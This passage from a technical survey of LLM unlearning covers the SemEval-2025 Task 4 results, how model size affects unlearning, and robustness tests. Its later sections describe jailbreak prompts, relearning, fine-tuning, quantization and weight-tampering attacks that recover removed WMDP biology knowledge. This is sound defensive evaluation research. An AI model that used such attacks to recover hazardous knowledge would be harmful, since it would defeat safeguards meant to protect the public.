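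The privacy score determined the order of the top teams. Only three teams scored high on it with the 7B model, and most of the others scored close to zero. AILS-NTUA finished 0.22 ahead of ZJUKLAB. Privacy added 0.27 to that lead, and the other two components reduced it by 0.05. If the organisers had averaged only $T$ and MMLU, ZJUKLAB would have won with 0.71, and AILS-NTUA and YNU would have tied at 0.635.

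SHA256 had the highest score and would have won without the MMLU floor, although its model had lost about 90 percent of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. That loss lowered its average by only 0.07. Without the floor, plain gradient ascent would also have beaten the fourth-placed team, even though its model had lost its knowledge of the retain set as well as the forget set.

On the 1B model, AILS-NTUA won again with 0.688, followed by SHA256 (0.652) and Atyaephyra (0.586). Mr. Snuffleupagus was fourth on both models, while ZJUKLAB fell from second to fifth and YNU left the top five. The rule change explains part of this. With no floor, SHA256 could stay in the ranking, and all five leaders had MMLU scores between 0.242 and 0.250, so MMLU hardly separated them. A task-vector model from Salas-Jimenez and colleagues had a $T$ of zero but still came sixth of 24 because it scored 0.98 on privacy.

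### How the leading systems worked

AILS-NTUA used GradDiff, one of the oldest losses in the contest. Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe the procedure around it:

1. Freeze the original weights and train only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the layers.
2. Cut the forget set into chunks of 32 examples.
3. Match each chunk with seven times as many retain examples, taken in order and starting again from the top when they run out.
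4. Put one forget example and seven retain examples in every batch, one on each of the eight GPUs.
5. Train for five epochs on the chunk, then restart the optimiser and learning-rate schedule for the next one.

The large share of retain examples protects the six retain scores in $T$. The adapters limit how far the model can move, which helps to keep MMLU above the floor. The number of epochs per chunk sets the privacy score, which turned out to be very sensitive. These are averages over three seeds on the public training data:

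| Epochs per chunk | Privacy | $T$ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.828 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| 7 | 0.585 | 0.944 | 0.653 |

After four epochs, the attack's AUC was 0.94, so the forget texts were still easy to identify. After seven, it was 0.29, which means the model was over-unlearned. Going from four epochs to five raised the final score by more than the gap between first and second place in the contest.

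ZJUKLAB, from Zhejiang University, tried to reach the same balance by merging two models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained both with NPO and the two usual retain losses, but with different settings. One model forgot too much (an AUC of 0.022) and the other too little (0.818). The merging method, TIES, keeps the largest changes in each set of adapters (here the top 80 percent), picks the dominant direction of change for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. On the public data, the merged model had an AUC of 0.501 and a final score of 0.806.

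On the hidden data its privacy score fell from 0.997 to 0.048, which accounts for almost all of the drop to 0.487. The AUC was probably about 0.02, since the model had forgotten nearly everything. The team suspects that differences between the two datasets caused the drop. The result also depended heavily on the merging method, as four others scored between 0.244 and 0.561 on the public data. A merge that balances two opposite errors on one dataset can easily fail to do so on another with a different number of training steps.

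Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, looked for the layers that hold the facts. They added noise to a person's name in a question, which made the model answer wrongly, and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the first few layers was enough to recover the right answer, so they trained only layers 0 to 5. They used GradDiff with a retain weight that rises whenever the retain loss gets worse. They attribute the collapse in MMLU to training for too many steps on a hidden set larger than they had tuned for.

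The other three teams in the table's top five used different methods. YNU trained on random answers and then alternated between gradient ascent on forget texts and ordinary training on retain texts. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Dosajh and Sanghi, 2025) used a version of RMU. The team had the best MMLU score of the five but scored only 0.145 on continuing the retained Wikipedia biographies, probably because the forget and retain texts are so alike here that scrambling one also scrambles the other. *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) introduces a forget loss that is the reciprocal of the ordinary training loss. Its gradient shrinks as the model forgets, which prevents the runaway updates of gradient ascent, but the team still scored zero on privacy.

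### Good scores from broken text

The two leading teams both report that their models sometimes wrote nonsense. ZJUKLAB's model repeated the digit 6 when asked for a forgotten email address and when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its accuracy on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35, although its MMLU score on the public data was 0.480, close to the original 0.494. As with NPO on WMDP, the training loss does not specify what should replace the old answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model easily falls back on digits because the invented biographies contain so many of them. AILS-NTUA's model often repeated the number 10, including in answers to general questions.

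The contest's score largely does not detect this, because MMLU is multiple-choice and a string of digits counts as forgetting. Digits can score better than a sensible wrong answer. Premptis and colleagues trained OLMo on the retain set alone to approximate a retrained model. It still scored a ROUGE of 0.59 on the biographies of invented people in the forget set, because they all follow one template. It also answered about a fifth of the questions about those people correctly, because every email address is built from the person's name. Its $T$ was therefore only 0.844. ZJUKLAB and SHA256 both scored higher than this on the hidden data, which is a sign of over-unlearning.

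The privacy target is also slightly wrong. The same retrained model had an AUC of 0.449, and ZJUKLAB measured 0.46 for OLMo before the organisers' fine-tuning. A model that never learned the forget texts would therefore lose 0.08 to 0.10 of its privacy score.

Premptis and colleagues also had a version that produced much better text but was too slow to submit. It used a batch size of 1 on a single GPU. The model continued retained texts correctly and wrote fluent but different endings for most of the forgotten ones, and its MMLU score rose to 0.519. Under the contest's scoring rule, it would have scored below their best configuration on the same public data, about 0.69 against 0.75, because its privacy score was only 0.674.

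### What a blind test can and cannot settle

ZJUKLAB scored 0.806 by its own figures and AILS-NTUA scored 0.75 by its own, but AILS-NTUA scored much higher than ZJUKLAB on the hidden test, with no change to either method. An ordinary paper reports only its own figures. Every team in the contest also had a reason to tune its method well, which removes the poorly tuned baselines that distort many papers' comparisons.

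AILS-NTUA's lead of 0.22 is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed, because the final score of its best configuration varied by only about 0.02 between seeds. ZJUKLAB and YNU are better treated as tied, since their scores differ by only 0.017.

It is much less clear that the winning *method* was the best. The organisers' GradDiff baseline used the same loss and learning rate as the winner and scored 0.243. They ran it for ten epochs with a batch size of 32 and did not tune it. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) shows how poorly such fixed settings suit the 7B model. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and the KL variant all drove memorisation of the forget and retain sets to zero, though GradDiff later recovered some of the retain set.

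The winners' own trials also suggest that the training procedure around the loss affects the results. In two runs on their small validation set, reducing only the batch size from 32 to 8 raised $T$ from 0.450 to 0.926. Replacing the adapters with ordinary training of the last eight layers still gave a final score of 0.712. When they alternated between gradient ascent and retain training, $T$ never rose above 0.126, yet YNU came third with a version of that method.

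Software problems also affected the ranking. Several teams had no machine with more than one GPU, and the organisers had to modify almost all the submitted code by hand to make it run on their own machines. In *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Bronec and Helcl (2025) used NPO with LoRA adapters. A bug stopped their program early on the 7B model, and the corrected version came third on the 1B model.

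To separate the effect of the forget loss from that of the engineering, someone would need to keep AILS-NTUA's chunks, adapters and batches and change only the loss. Premptis and colleagues did not try NPO, which may work as well as or better than GradDiff in their procedure.

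## How model size changes the ranking

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran the SemEval contest on models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and several teams changed rank between the two, though the rules also differed. Knowledge might be harder to remove from larger models, or those models might lose less capability or suit different methods. Each possibility needs its own evidence. For example, every method could leave more knowledge in a larger model without changing the ranking.

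### Whether larger models are harder to unlearn

Published results on the effect of model size conflict. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on RWKU, the benchmark on famous people. Its method, PURGE, uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that contain none of a list of terms describing the target. After unlearning, scores on the forget questions rose with model size on all three kinds of test, so the larger models kept more of the target knowledge.

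Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, found no such trend in the same family. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TOFU, then used SimNPO and their own method, MASC, to unlearn 10 percent of it. After unlearning, the ROUGE score on the forget questions was near 0.4 at every size, and results on paraphrased questions were similar.

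For MASC, this result is partly due to the method's design. MASC lowers a forget token's score only until the token stops dominating the model's ten most likely alternatives, and it ends training once enough tokens meet this condition. Every model therefore stops at about the same level of forgetting. The SimNPO results are better evidence because they show the same pattern without such a rule.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, got opposite results from two tests of the same models. They trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. The models learned to answer about 80 percent of the unseen questions about the other half. Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned some of those unseen questions and tested each model both by asking the questions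 and by having it complete the biographies.

After unlearning with gradient ascent and a retain loss, larger models were worse than smaller ones at answering the questions but better at completing the biographies with the same facts. SimNPO gave similar results. Refusal training was the extreme case, with accuracy on the biographies never falling below 98 percent in the 20-million-parameter model. A test that used only questions would have made unlearning look easier in the larger models.

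The study also varied how often each biography appeared in training, with common ones appearing ten times as often as rare ones. For the 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20 percent for both common and rare biographies. But the model kept about 20 points more accuracy in completing the common biographies than the rare ones. This effect appeared at every model size. A follow-up on OLMo-7B also found that rare facts were easier to remove than common ones, but it tested only one model size.

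*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text. After NPO, the 7B model still gave exact answers to 21.8 percent of the single-step forget questions and the 13B model to 36.1 percent. The paper attributes the gap to larger models storing information more redundantly. But a gentler update to the 13B model could also explain the gap, since that model kept more of its general abilities too.

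### How the measure can reconcile these results

Whether a larger model looks harder to unlearn can depend on how forgetting is measured. Suppose unlearning lowers a small model's accuracy on the forget questions from 40 to 20 percent and a large model's from 80 to 40 percent. The large model looks harder to unlearn if we compare final accuracy, but easier if we compare percentage points lost. If we compare the share of original accuracy lost, size made no difference, because both models lost half.

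The PURGE result compares scores after unlearning without correcting for what each model knew beforehand. RWKU tests facts learned in pretraining, and models differ greatly in how many they know. *RWKU* (2024) reports forget-set scores before unlearning of 79.6 for Llama-3 8B, 53.8 for Llama-2 7B and 51.8 for Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. In the main PURGE experiment, on Phi-3 Mini, unlearning lowered the scores by only 6 to 12 points, so a modest difference in starting knowledge among the three Qwen models would be enough to produce the reported trend.

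The same correction changes the meaning of the TOFU result. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that before unlearning, ROUGE on the original questions grew with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{0.27}$, so it doubled between 0.5B and 7B. The 7B score was close to 1, so the 0.5B score was probably near 0.5. If both ended near 0.4, unlearning removed about 60 percent of the larger model's score and 20 percent of the smaller one's, which would mean that larger models were easier to unlearn by that measure.

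To estimate how much of the remaining 0.4 is knowledge, we need a reference score from models that never learned the material. Before any training on TOFU, the 0.5B model scored 0.20 and the 7B model scored 0.43. After unlearning, the smaller model was therefore still well above its starting score, while the larger one was about back to where it started. This comparison is imperfect because a model that hasn't been trained on TOFU hasn't learned the style of its answers. A retrained model at each size would be a better reference.

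Di Gennaro and colleagues also tested only questions, both original and reworded. Their finding is compatible with the GPT-2 result, where the knowledge survived in a different format. Together, these results suggest that larger models usually start with more of the targeted knowledge, and that how much they seem to keep after unlearning depends on the starting score and the kind of test.

A benchmark can control for starting knowledge by using only facts that the model could state before unlearning. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) does this with invented people whose personal details were trained into a 1B and a 7B model. The 7B model memorised more of the people at first, so a comparison across sizes could also keep only the facts that every model knew. The two LACUNA models still cannot isolate the effect of size, because the 1B model comes from the OLMo-2 family and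 the 7B model from OLMo-3, which has no 1B version.

### Whether larger models lose less capability

Most of the evidence suggests that unlearning damages larger models less, but it has the same problem with starting scores. In the Qwen experiments on TOFU, utility after unlearning rose with size for both methods, roughly as $N^{0.15}$. The fitted curve for SimNPO rises from about 0.42 at 0.5B to 0.62 at 7B. Di Gennaro and colleagues do not divide these values by each model's utility before unlearning. The smaller models had learned the forget set less well, and probably the retain set too, so they may have had less utility to lose.

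Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven methods on TOFU using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They report that smaller models tended to forget too much, lose more of the knowledge they were meant to keep, and reveal more about which data the developer had removed. This agrees with the LLaVA result, where the larger model changed less in both respects. They did not test small models on MUSE because these performed too poorly on it even before unlearning.

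PURGE fits this pattern less well, since its utility scores were stable at all three model sizes. But it also removed relatively little of the target knowledge, and a weak update is unlikely to do damage at any size.

A large model can also keep its general score after unlearning while losing most of its above-chance accuracy on a subject close to the removed material. In the original WMDP experiments described above, RMU barely lowered overall MMLU accuracy on Zephyr-7B or Yi-34B but sharply lowered accuracy on computer security. With the 25 percent expected from guessing subtracted, Zephyr-7B lost 50 percent of its score on that subject and Yi-34B lost 64 percent. The models come from different families and the subject has few questions, so this difference is not evidence that larger models lose more.

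### Whether the order of methods changes

The clearest reversal is in the calibrated comparison by Wang and colleagues, which mixes each unlearned model with the original to bring retention to a similar level. The table gives their results for TOFU's 10 percent task on Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama-2-7B. Forget scores measure extraction strength on the original answers, where lower is better. The retention columns show the percentage of the original model's retain score that each mixed model kept.

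| Method | Phi-1.5, forget score | Phi-1.5, retention (%) | Llama-2-7B, forget score | Llama-2-7B, retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 100 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 86 | 0.49 | 85 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 92 | 0.37 | 94 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.49 | 100 | 0.28 | 94 |
| GradDiff | 0.49 | 100 | 0.10 | 94 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 98 | 0.75 | 95 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.55 | 94 | 0.74 | 91 |

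GradDiff ranks fourth of six on Phi-1.5, just behind the KL variant, but first by a wide margin on Llama-2-7B. Gradient ascent drops from first to fourth. On the 5 percent task, it drops further, from first on Phi-1.5 to last on Llama-2-7B.

Imperfect calibration explains part of the change in ranking. On Phi-1.5, GradDiff kept all of the original retain score, while NPO and gradient ascent, which forgot the most, kept 92 and 86 percent. GradDiff might have ranked higher if retention had been properly matched. On Llama-2-7B, the three methods that forgot the most have nearly equal retention, so their order is more reliable.

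The reversal also depends on the wording of the test. On paraphrased answers, the top three methods on both models are GradDiff, the KL variant and NPO, in that order. This is only weak evidence that the ranking holds across models, because the three are effectively tied on Llama-2-7B, with scores of 0.120, 0.124 and 0.124. On Phi-1.5, GradDiff led but kept only 83 percent of the retain score for paraphrases, against 96 to 98 percent for the other two.

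Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is harder in smaller models, but their two models also differ in architecture, training data and how well they had memorised TOFU. Tuning is another possible cause, since they recommend the same retain weight for GradDiff on both models but a separate layer and constant for RMU on each. A retain weight that suits Llama-2-7B may have made GradDiff too weak on Phi-1.5, where it lowered the forget score by only 7 percent of its original value.

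Unlearning methods can rank differently across model families even at similar sizes. In the WMDP++ results above, RMU kept the most MMLU accuracy of five methods on Zephyr-7B but came fourth on Llama-3-8B. Ataee and Triantafillou tested four models and likewise found that a method's pattern of internal damage varied with the model and the benchmark. A reversal between two families is therefore not enough to show that size affects the ranking.

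Within one model family, the changes look smaller. In the six-method comparison from *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, SimNPO led on TOFU with both the 3B and 8B Llama models, while GradDiff fell from fourth on the 3B model to last on the 8B. But the methods in second to fourth place on the 3B model were only 0.012 apart. The paper also reports combined scores for SimNPO of 0.681 at 1B, 0.688 at 3B and 0.752 at 8B. The 3B and 8B scores are each more than 0.02 below those in the paper's main comparison. That difference is larger than SimNPO's 0.017 lead on the 3B model, so gaps this small cannot show that model size changed the ranking.

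How strongly a run unlearns can matter more than the size of the model. Adding the paper's CLReg term raised SimNPO's score by 0.050 at 1B, 0.097 at 3B and 0.045 at 8B. The gain was largest at 3B because the SimNPO run there had unlearned too little, which left more to correct. Someone who tested only the 1B and 3B models might have concluded that CLReg helps more as models grow.

A convincing test would run several methods on at least three sizes of one model family and repeat the full hyperparameter search at each size. Existing comparisons do only part of this. The six-method comparison used a fixed learning rate, and Yüce and colleagues retuned only the learning rate when they moved from 1B to 8B. Even that retuning matters for the ranking, because reusing the 1B learning rates would have hurt RMU far more than GradDiff or NPO.

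### Results at 13 billion parameters and above

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, ran several standard methods on Llama-2-13B. Their own method leaves the large model's weights alone and adjusts its output with two smaller models, one fine-tuned on the forget set and one on the retain set. With $a_f$ and $a_r$ for the probabilities from these two models, the adjusted score of each possible next token is

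$$\log p_0(y|x) - \alpha\big[\log a_f(y|x) - \log a_r(y|x)\big].$$

A token becomes less likely if the forget-trained model prefers it much more strongly than the retain-trained model does. The table compares their MUSE News results with those for Llama-2-7B from the original MUSE paper. Each cell gives knowledge of the forget articles, then knowledge of the retain articles.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
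|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 33.1 / 55.0 | 38.1 / 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GradDiff | 31.0 / 27.3 | 0 / 0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 54.6 / 40.5 | 28.8 / 34.3 |
| UCD | – | 36.4 / 43.9 |

NPO retains more capability than GradDiff at both sizes, and gradient ascent destroys both models. GradDiff's collapse at 13B may come from its settings, because Suriyakumar and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for UCD but ran the other methods from the benchmarks' public code. UCD's lead is therefore over baselines that were tuned less.

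The reported Llama-2-70B results cover only UCD and a retrained model, because NPO ran out of memory on eight H200 processors. Ordinary training with AdamW takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 1,120 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters, which nearly fills the processors' combined 1,128 gigabytes. NPO also needs the original model's probabilities, and storing a second copy of the weights to compute them would take another 140 gigabytes. Training small adapters would need much less memory, so the failure does not rule out using NPO at this size.

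UCD came close to the retrained 70B model on forgetting and had higher utility on TOFU, about 0.62 against 0.45. But the retrained model looks weak. Di Gennaro and colleagues report a utility of 0.61 for a retrained Llama-2-7B, so the fine-tuning probably did not suit the 70B model.

Most evidence on methods that change the weights of models this large concerns RMU, and the results are mixed. Its developers lowered Yi-34B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to close to chance. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 81.5 to 83.0 percent, although the same method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 32.9 percent. Yi-34B and Qwen3-32B are almost the same size, so the more likely causes of their different results are the model family, the implementation and the choice of layer and constant. Ataee and Triantafillou also left Qwen3-32B out of their TOFU and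 MUSE News tests because these exceeded their compute budget.

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) covers a wider range of model sizes. Its method distorts the numerical form of a prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In one test, models with a few billion to hundreds of billions of parameters could repeat ordinary prompts exactly but not corrupted ones, which suggests that the distortion affects large and small models similarly. The test does not measure how much of the targeted knowledge a user could still obtain, and all of that knowledge remains in the weights.

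### What carries over to frontier-scale models

Most comparisons use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues noted in 2025 that experiments were largely limited to models under 10 billion, and questioned whether the methods would work on larger ones.

The fitted trends cannot fill this gap. If utility after SimNPO kept growing at the rate measured on Qwen, it would pass its maximum value of 1 at about 170 billion parameters. The trend must therefore flatten at some point, but results from four models between 0.5B and 7B do not show where. The forgetting scores are even harder to extrapolate because they fluctuated between sizes without a clear direction.

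Some broad findings are more likely to hold for larger models. Gradient ascent without a retain loss has ruined models of many sizes and families, and there is no evidence that a larger model would avoid this. Larger models also tend to know more of the target beforehand, so a developer should expect to have more to remove and test for it in several formats. Small differences between methods on an 8B model, and the settings tuned for it, are much weaker evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

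A developer with several sizes of the same model can test part of the extrapolation directly. The developer should run the leading methods on at least three sizes, retune the learning rate and any choice of layer for each size, and use facts that every model stated correctly before unlearning. If the order of two methods keeps changing from size to size, both should be tested on the full-size model.

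## Which methods hold up under attack and further training

Most of the rankings so far come from asking models plain questions right after unlearning. Once a model is in use, people phrase questions in ways the benchmark did not include, customers fine-tune it for their own tasks, and developers compress it to save money. Each of these can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone, and two methods that scored the same beforehand can score very differently afterward.

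### Four kinds of test

Researchers use four main tests of whether forgetting lasts:

- Rephrased or adversarial prompts leave the model alone and change only the question, sometimes in a deliberate attempt to get around the unlearning.
- Relearning trains the unlearned model on some of the forget set, or on texts close to it.
- Fine-tuning on unrelated data trains the model on a task such as arithmetic. The person doing this may have no interest in the forgotten material.
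- Quantization lowers the precision of the parameters and involves no training at all.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers mainly has to worry about prompts and its own later changes to the model, while one that publishes the weights has to expect all four.

### Twelve methods on hazardous knowledge

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, an updated version of their 2025 study, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) used the same twelve methods to unlearn WMDP's biology texts from Llama-3 8B Instruct, then tested the resulting models with jailbreak prompts and further training. The further training used either the unlearned material (relearning) or unrelated tasks, which were math problems (GSM8K), sentiment classification (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Relearning generally undid more of the unlearning than the unrelated tasks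 did, with about a twentieth as many training examples.

Among the methods without robustness training, those that push outputs away from the original ones (GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO) generally resisted relearning better than RMU, RR, ELM and DPO. The order can reverse under unrelated fine-tuning, most clearly for NPO and RMU on multiple-choice accuracy. DPO was the most robust refusal method under unrelated fine-tuning but had no consistent advantage under relearning.

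The table shows this reversal in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. All values are percentages, and the first six rows show accuracy on the WMDP questions, where lower is better.

| Test on Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 60 | 32 |
| After fine-tuning on MNLI | 70 | 35 |
| After fine-tuning on SST-2 | 53 | 36 |
| After relearning | 69 | 79 |
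| After quantization | 36 | 29 |
| MMLU accuracy (higher is better) | 72 | 76 |
| GSM8K accuracy (higher is better) | 0 | 90 |

Fine-tuning on the unrelated tasks raised NPO's accuracy by 17 to 34 points and RMU's by at most 4. None of these tasks contains virology, so the NPO model must still have had much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning it on MNLI restored as much of that knowledge as training it on the forget texts did.

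A likely explanation is that the two methods do different kinds of damage. NPO left this model unable to solve a single GSM8K problem, so its low WMDP score partly reflected a general inability to answer. Training on any task with well-formed answers can restore the ability to answer, and the hazardous answers return with it. RMU's loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values, so further training on ordinary text should do little to change how the model handles virology. Training on virology papers acts directly on the activations that RMU scrambled.

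Three additions designed for robustness improved resistance to both kinds of training and to jailbreak prompts: sharpness-aware minimisation (NPO+SAM), invariant risk minimisation (NPO+IRM) and the meta-learning in TAR. NPO+IRM had an advantage because it trains on GSM8K, which is also one of the three unrelated tasks. A fourth addition, latent adversarial training, gave RMU+LAT no consistent gain over plain RMU. Fan and colleagues plotted the forget loss around each model's parameters and found a smooth surface for TAR and an irregular one for RMU+LAT. They conclude that RMU+LAT is robust only to small, local changes.

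Singh and colleagues claim similar durability for their own method, JensUn. They report that their models recovered little or none of the forgotten knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated topics, on the retain set or on part of the forget set, and after quantization to 8 and 4 bits. Their models also kept good answer quality, but the JensUn model that Yüce and colleagues tuned wrote very repetitive text. The durability claim needs an independent test that also measures text quality.

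Under jailbreak prompts, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO again did better than the representation methods. ELM had almost no resistance, while IDK+AP revealed almost no more than it did without the jailbreaks. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated more with resistance to relearning than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning, perhaps because jailbreaks and relearning both involve the forgotten subject.

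Fan and colleagues ranked overall robustness by measuring how much each method's WMDP accuracy rose under each test and averaging the ranks. A method ranks highly if it left little to recover, but also if it removed little in the first place. The original model, with no unlearning, would show almost no rise and come near the top. IDK+AP ranks above DPO for robustness, yet it came last of the twelve methods on forgetting and utility combined. The accuracy after each test is therefore more informative than the rise.

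### How a damaged model can look robust

A model that responds to every biology question with "@nate" will probably respond the same way to a cleverer question. Fan and colleagues suggest that the output-based methods resist jailbreaks because they leave the model unable to write an answer. On the written WMDP questions, the original model's answers matched the truth 70 percent of the time by Fan and colleagues' entailment score, compared with 16 percent for RMU, 2 percent for NPO and zero for SimNPO and TAR. Guessing among the four options would give about 25 percent.

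Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, because a model that always gives the same letter scores about 25 percent before and after every prompt attack. RMU's apparent resistance on Llama-3-8B in the WMDP++ cybersecurity results may be an example of this.

Two checks can distinguish robust unlearning from general damage to the model. The first is to run the same attack on harmless questions that the model should still answer. If accuracy is low on those too, resistance to the attack is weak evidence of robustness. The second is to fine-tune the model on an unrelated task, which can restore its ability to answer without teaching it anything about the target. NPO on Qwen2.5-14B failed both kinds of check.

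### Quantization and utility

Quantization can reverse unlearning because it rounds the model's parameters. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values. If unlearning moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.55 and the nearest allowed value to both is 0.6, the original and unlearned models end up with the same number. An 8-bit parameter can take 256 values, so more of the small changes remain after rounding.

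The same rounding can also damage the model, which lowers the forget score even without better unlearning. Fan and colleagues give results for NPO and RMU on two benchmarks. The MUSE Books scores measure knowledge of facts from the forget and retain texts, and the WMDP scores are accuracy on the hazardous questions and on MMLU.

| Benchmark and method | Forget score: full precision → 8-bit → 4-bit | Retained score: full precision → 8-bit → 4-bit |
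|---|---|---|
| MUSE Books, NPO | 2.1 → 2.1 → 30.3 | 55.3 → 52.9 → 48.8 |
| MUSE Books, RMU | 24.4 → 24.1 → 8.2 | 59.6 → 55.8 → 25.8 |
| WMDP, NPO | 28 → 28 → 28 | 46 → 46 → 46 |
| WMDP, RMU | 27 → 27 → 26 | 60 → 59 → 56 |

On Books, compressing the RMU model to 4 bits cuts its forget score by two-thirds and its retained score by more than half, so the lower forget score reflects a lost ability to answer rather than better unlearning. NPO has the opposite problem, as its forget score rises from 2 to 30 while its retained score falls by only 6.5 points.

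Even this jump is ambiguous. In the original MUSE results, a model retrained without the novels scored 28.9 on the same kind of question, because the fan wiki in the retain set covers some of the same facts. NPO had pushed the score far below 28.9, and quantization may only have reversed that excess drop. Quantizing the retrained model as well would settle the question.

Quantization hardly affected either method on WMDP, but this does not show that the unlearning is permanent. The Qwen2.5-14B model unlearned with NPO barely changed when quantized, yet it recovered 34 points after further training on MNLI.

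### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the widest set of attacks, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove WMDP's biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried five prompt-based attacks and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. The two methods not described above are RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, and PB&J, which alters activations in the directions that most reduce performance on the forget set while changing other outputs least.

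For each method they saved eight checkpoints and reported the one with the highest unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W_u) - (U_0 - U_u)}{W_0 - 0.25},$$

where $W_0$ and $W_u$ are the WMDP accuracies of the original and unlearned models and $U_0$ and $U_u$ their utilities. Utility gives a weight of one-half to MT-Bench and a quarter each to MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. An untouched model scores 0, and a model that only guesses on WMDP and loses nothing else scores 1. The utility column below follows from the published test scores and these weights.

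| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP (%) | Highest under prompt attacks (%) | Highest after tampering (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0.65 |
| RR | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.64 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.62 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.59 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.60 |
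| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 | 0.60 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.28 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.27 |

RR has the highest unlearning score, but that score does not include the attacks. After tampering, RR's accuracy is 66 percent, and the accuracy of ELM, which ranks second, returns to the original model's level. TAR is the only method that stays below 57 percent, but the resulting model can barely write, so Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness unremarkable.

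A single training step on harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The paper states that no fine-tuning run took more than 16 steps, but its appendix lists runs of up to 50, so the highest figures may come from the longer runs.

These results only partly agree with the twelve-method study by Fan and colleagues. Both studies find that latent adversarial training does not improve RMU, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the later study took many of its settings from this one. GradDiff resisted relearning better than RMU in the twelve-method study but did worse here, reaching 67 percent after tampering compared with 57 for RMU. The tampering column gives the worst result from several attacks, including training on harmless and unrelated text, so it combines conditions that the later study separates.

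An evaluator can compare methods with fewer than the eleven attacks, because three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well the attacks worked across 65 unlearned models. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. A short fine-tuning test therefore gives a reasonable, cautious estimate of what unknown prompts could extract, though the evidence covers only one base model and multiple-choice questions. How well tampering worked on WMDP was a poor predictor of the same models' scores on the institute's own biology test.

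### Adversarial prompts on TOFU

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, from August 2026, compares six unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using TOFU's invented authors. Four methods change the model's weights, and two change its prompt. Of those two, SPUL puts a learned sequence of vectors in front of the prompt, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer to the question whose answer should be forgotten. Attack success is the percentage of replies to adversarial prompts that a judge model scored above 0.2 for leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1.

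| Method | Forget quality, 1 percent task | Forget quality, 10 percent task | Utility, 1 percent task | Attack success, 1 percent task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.497 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 0.484 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 0.495 | 84.3 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | 0.445 | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.228 | – |

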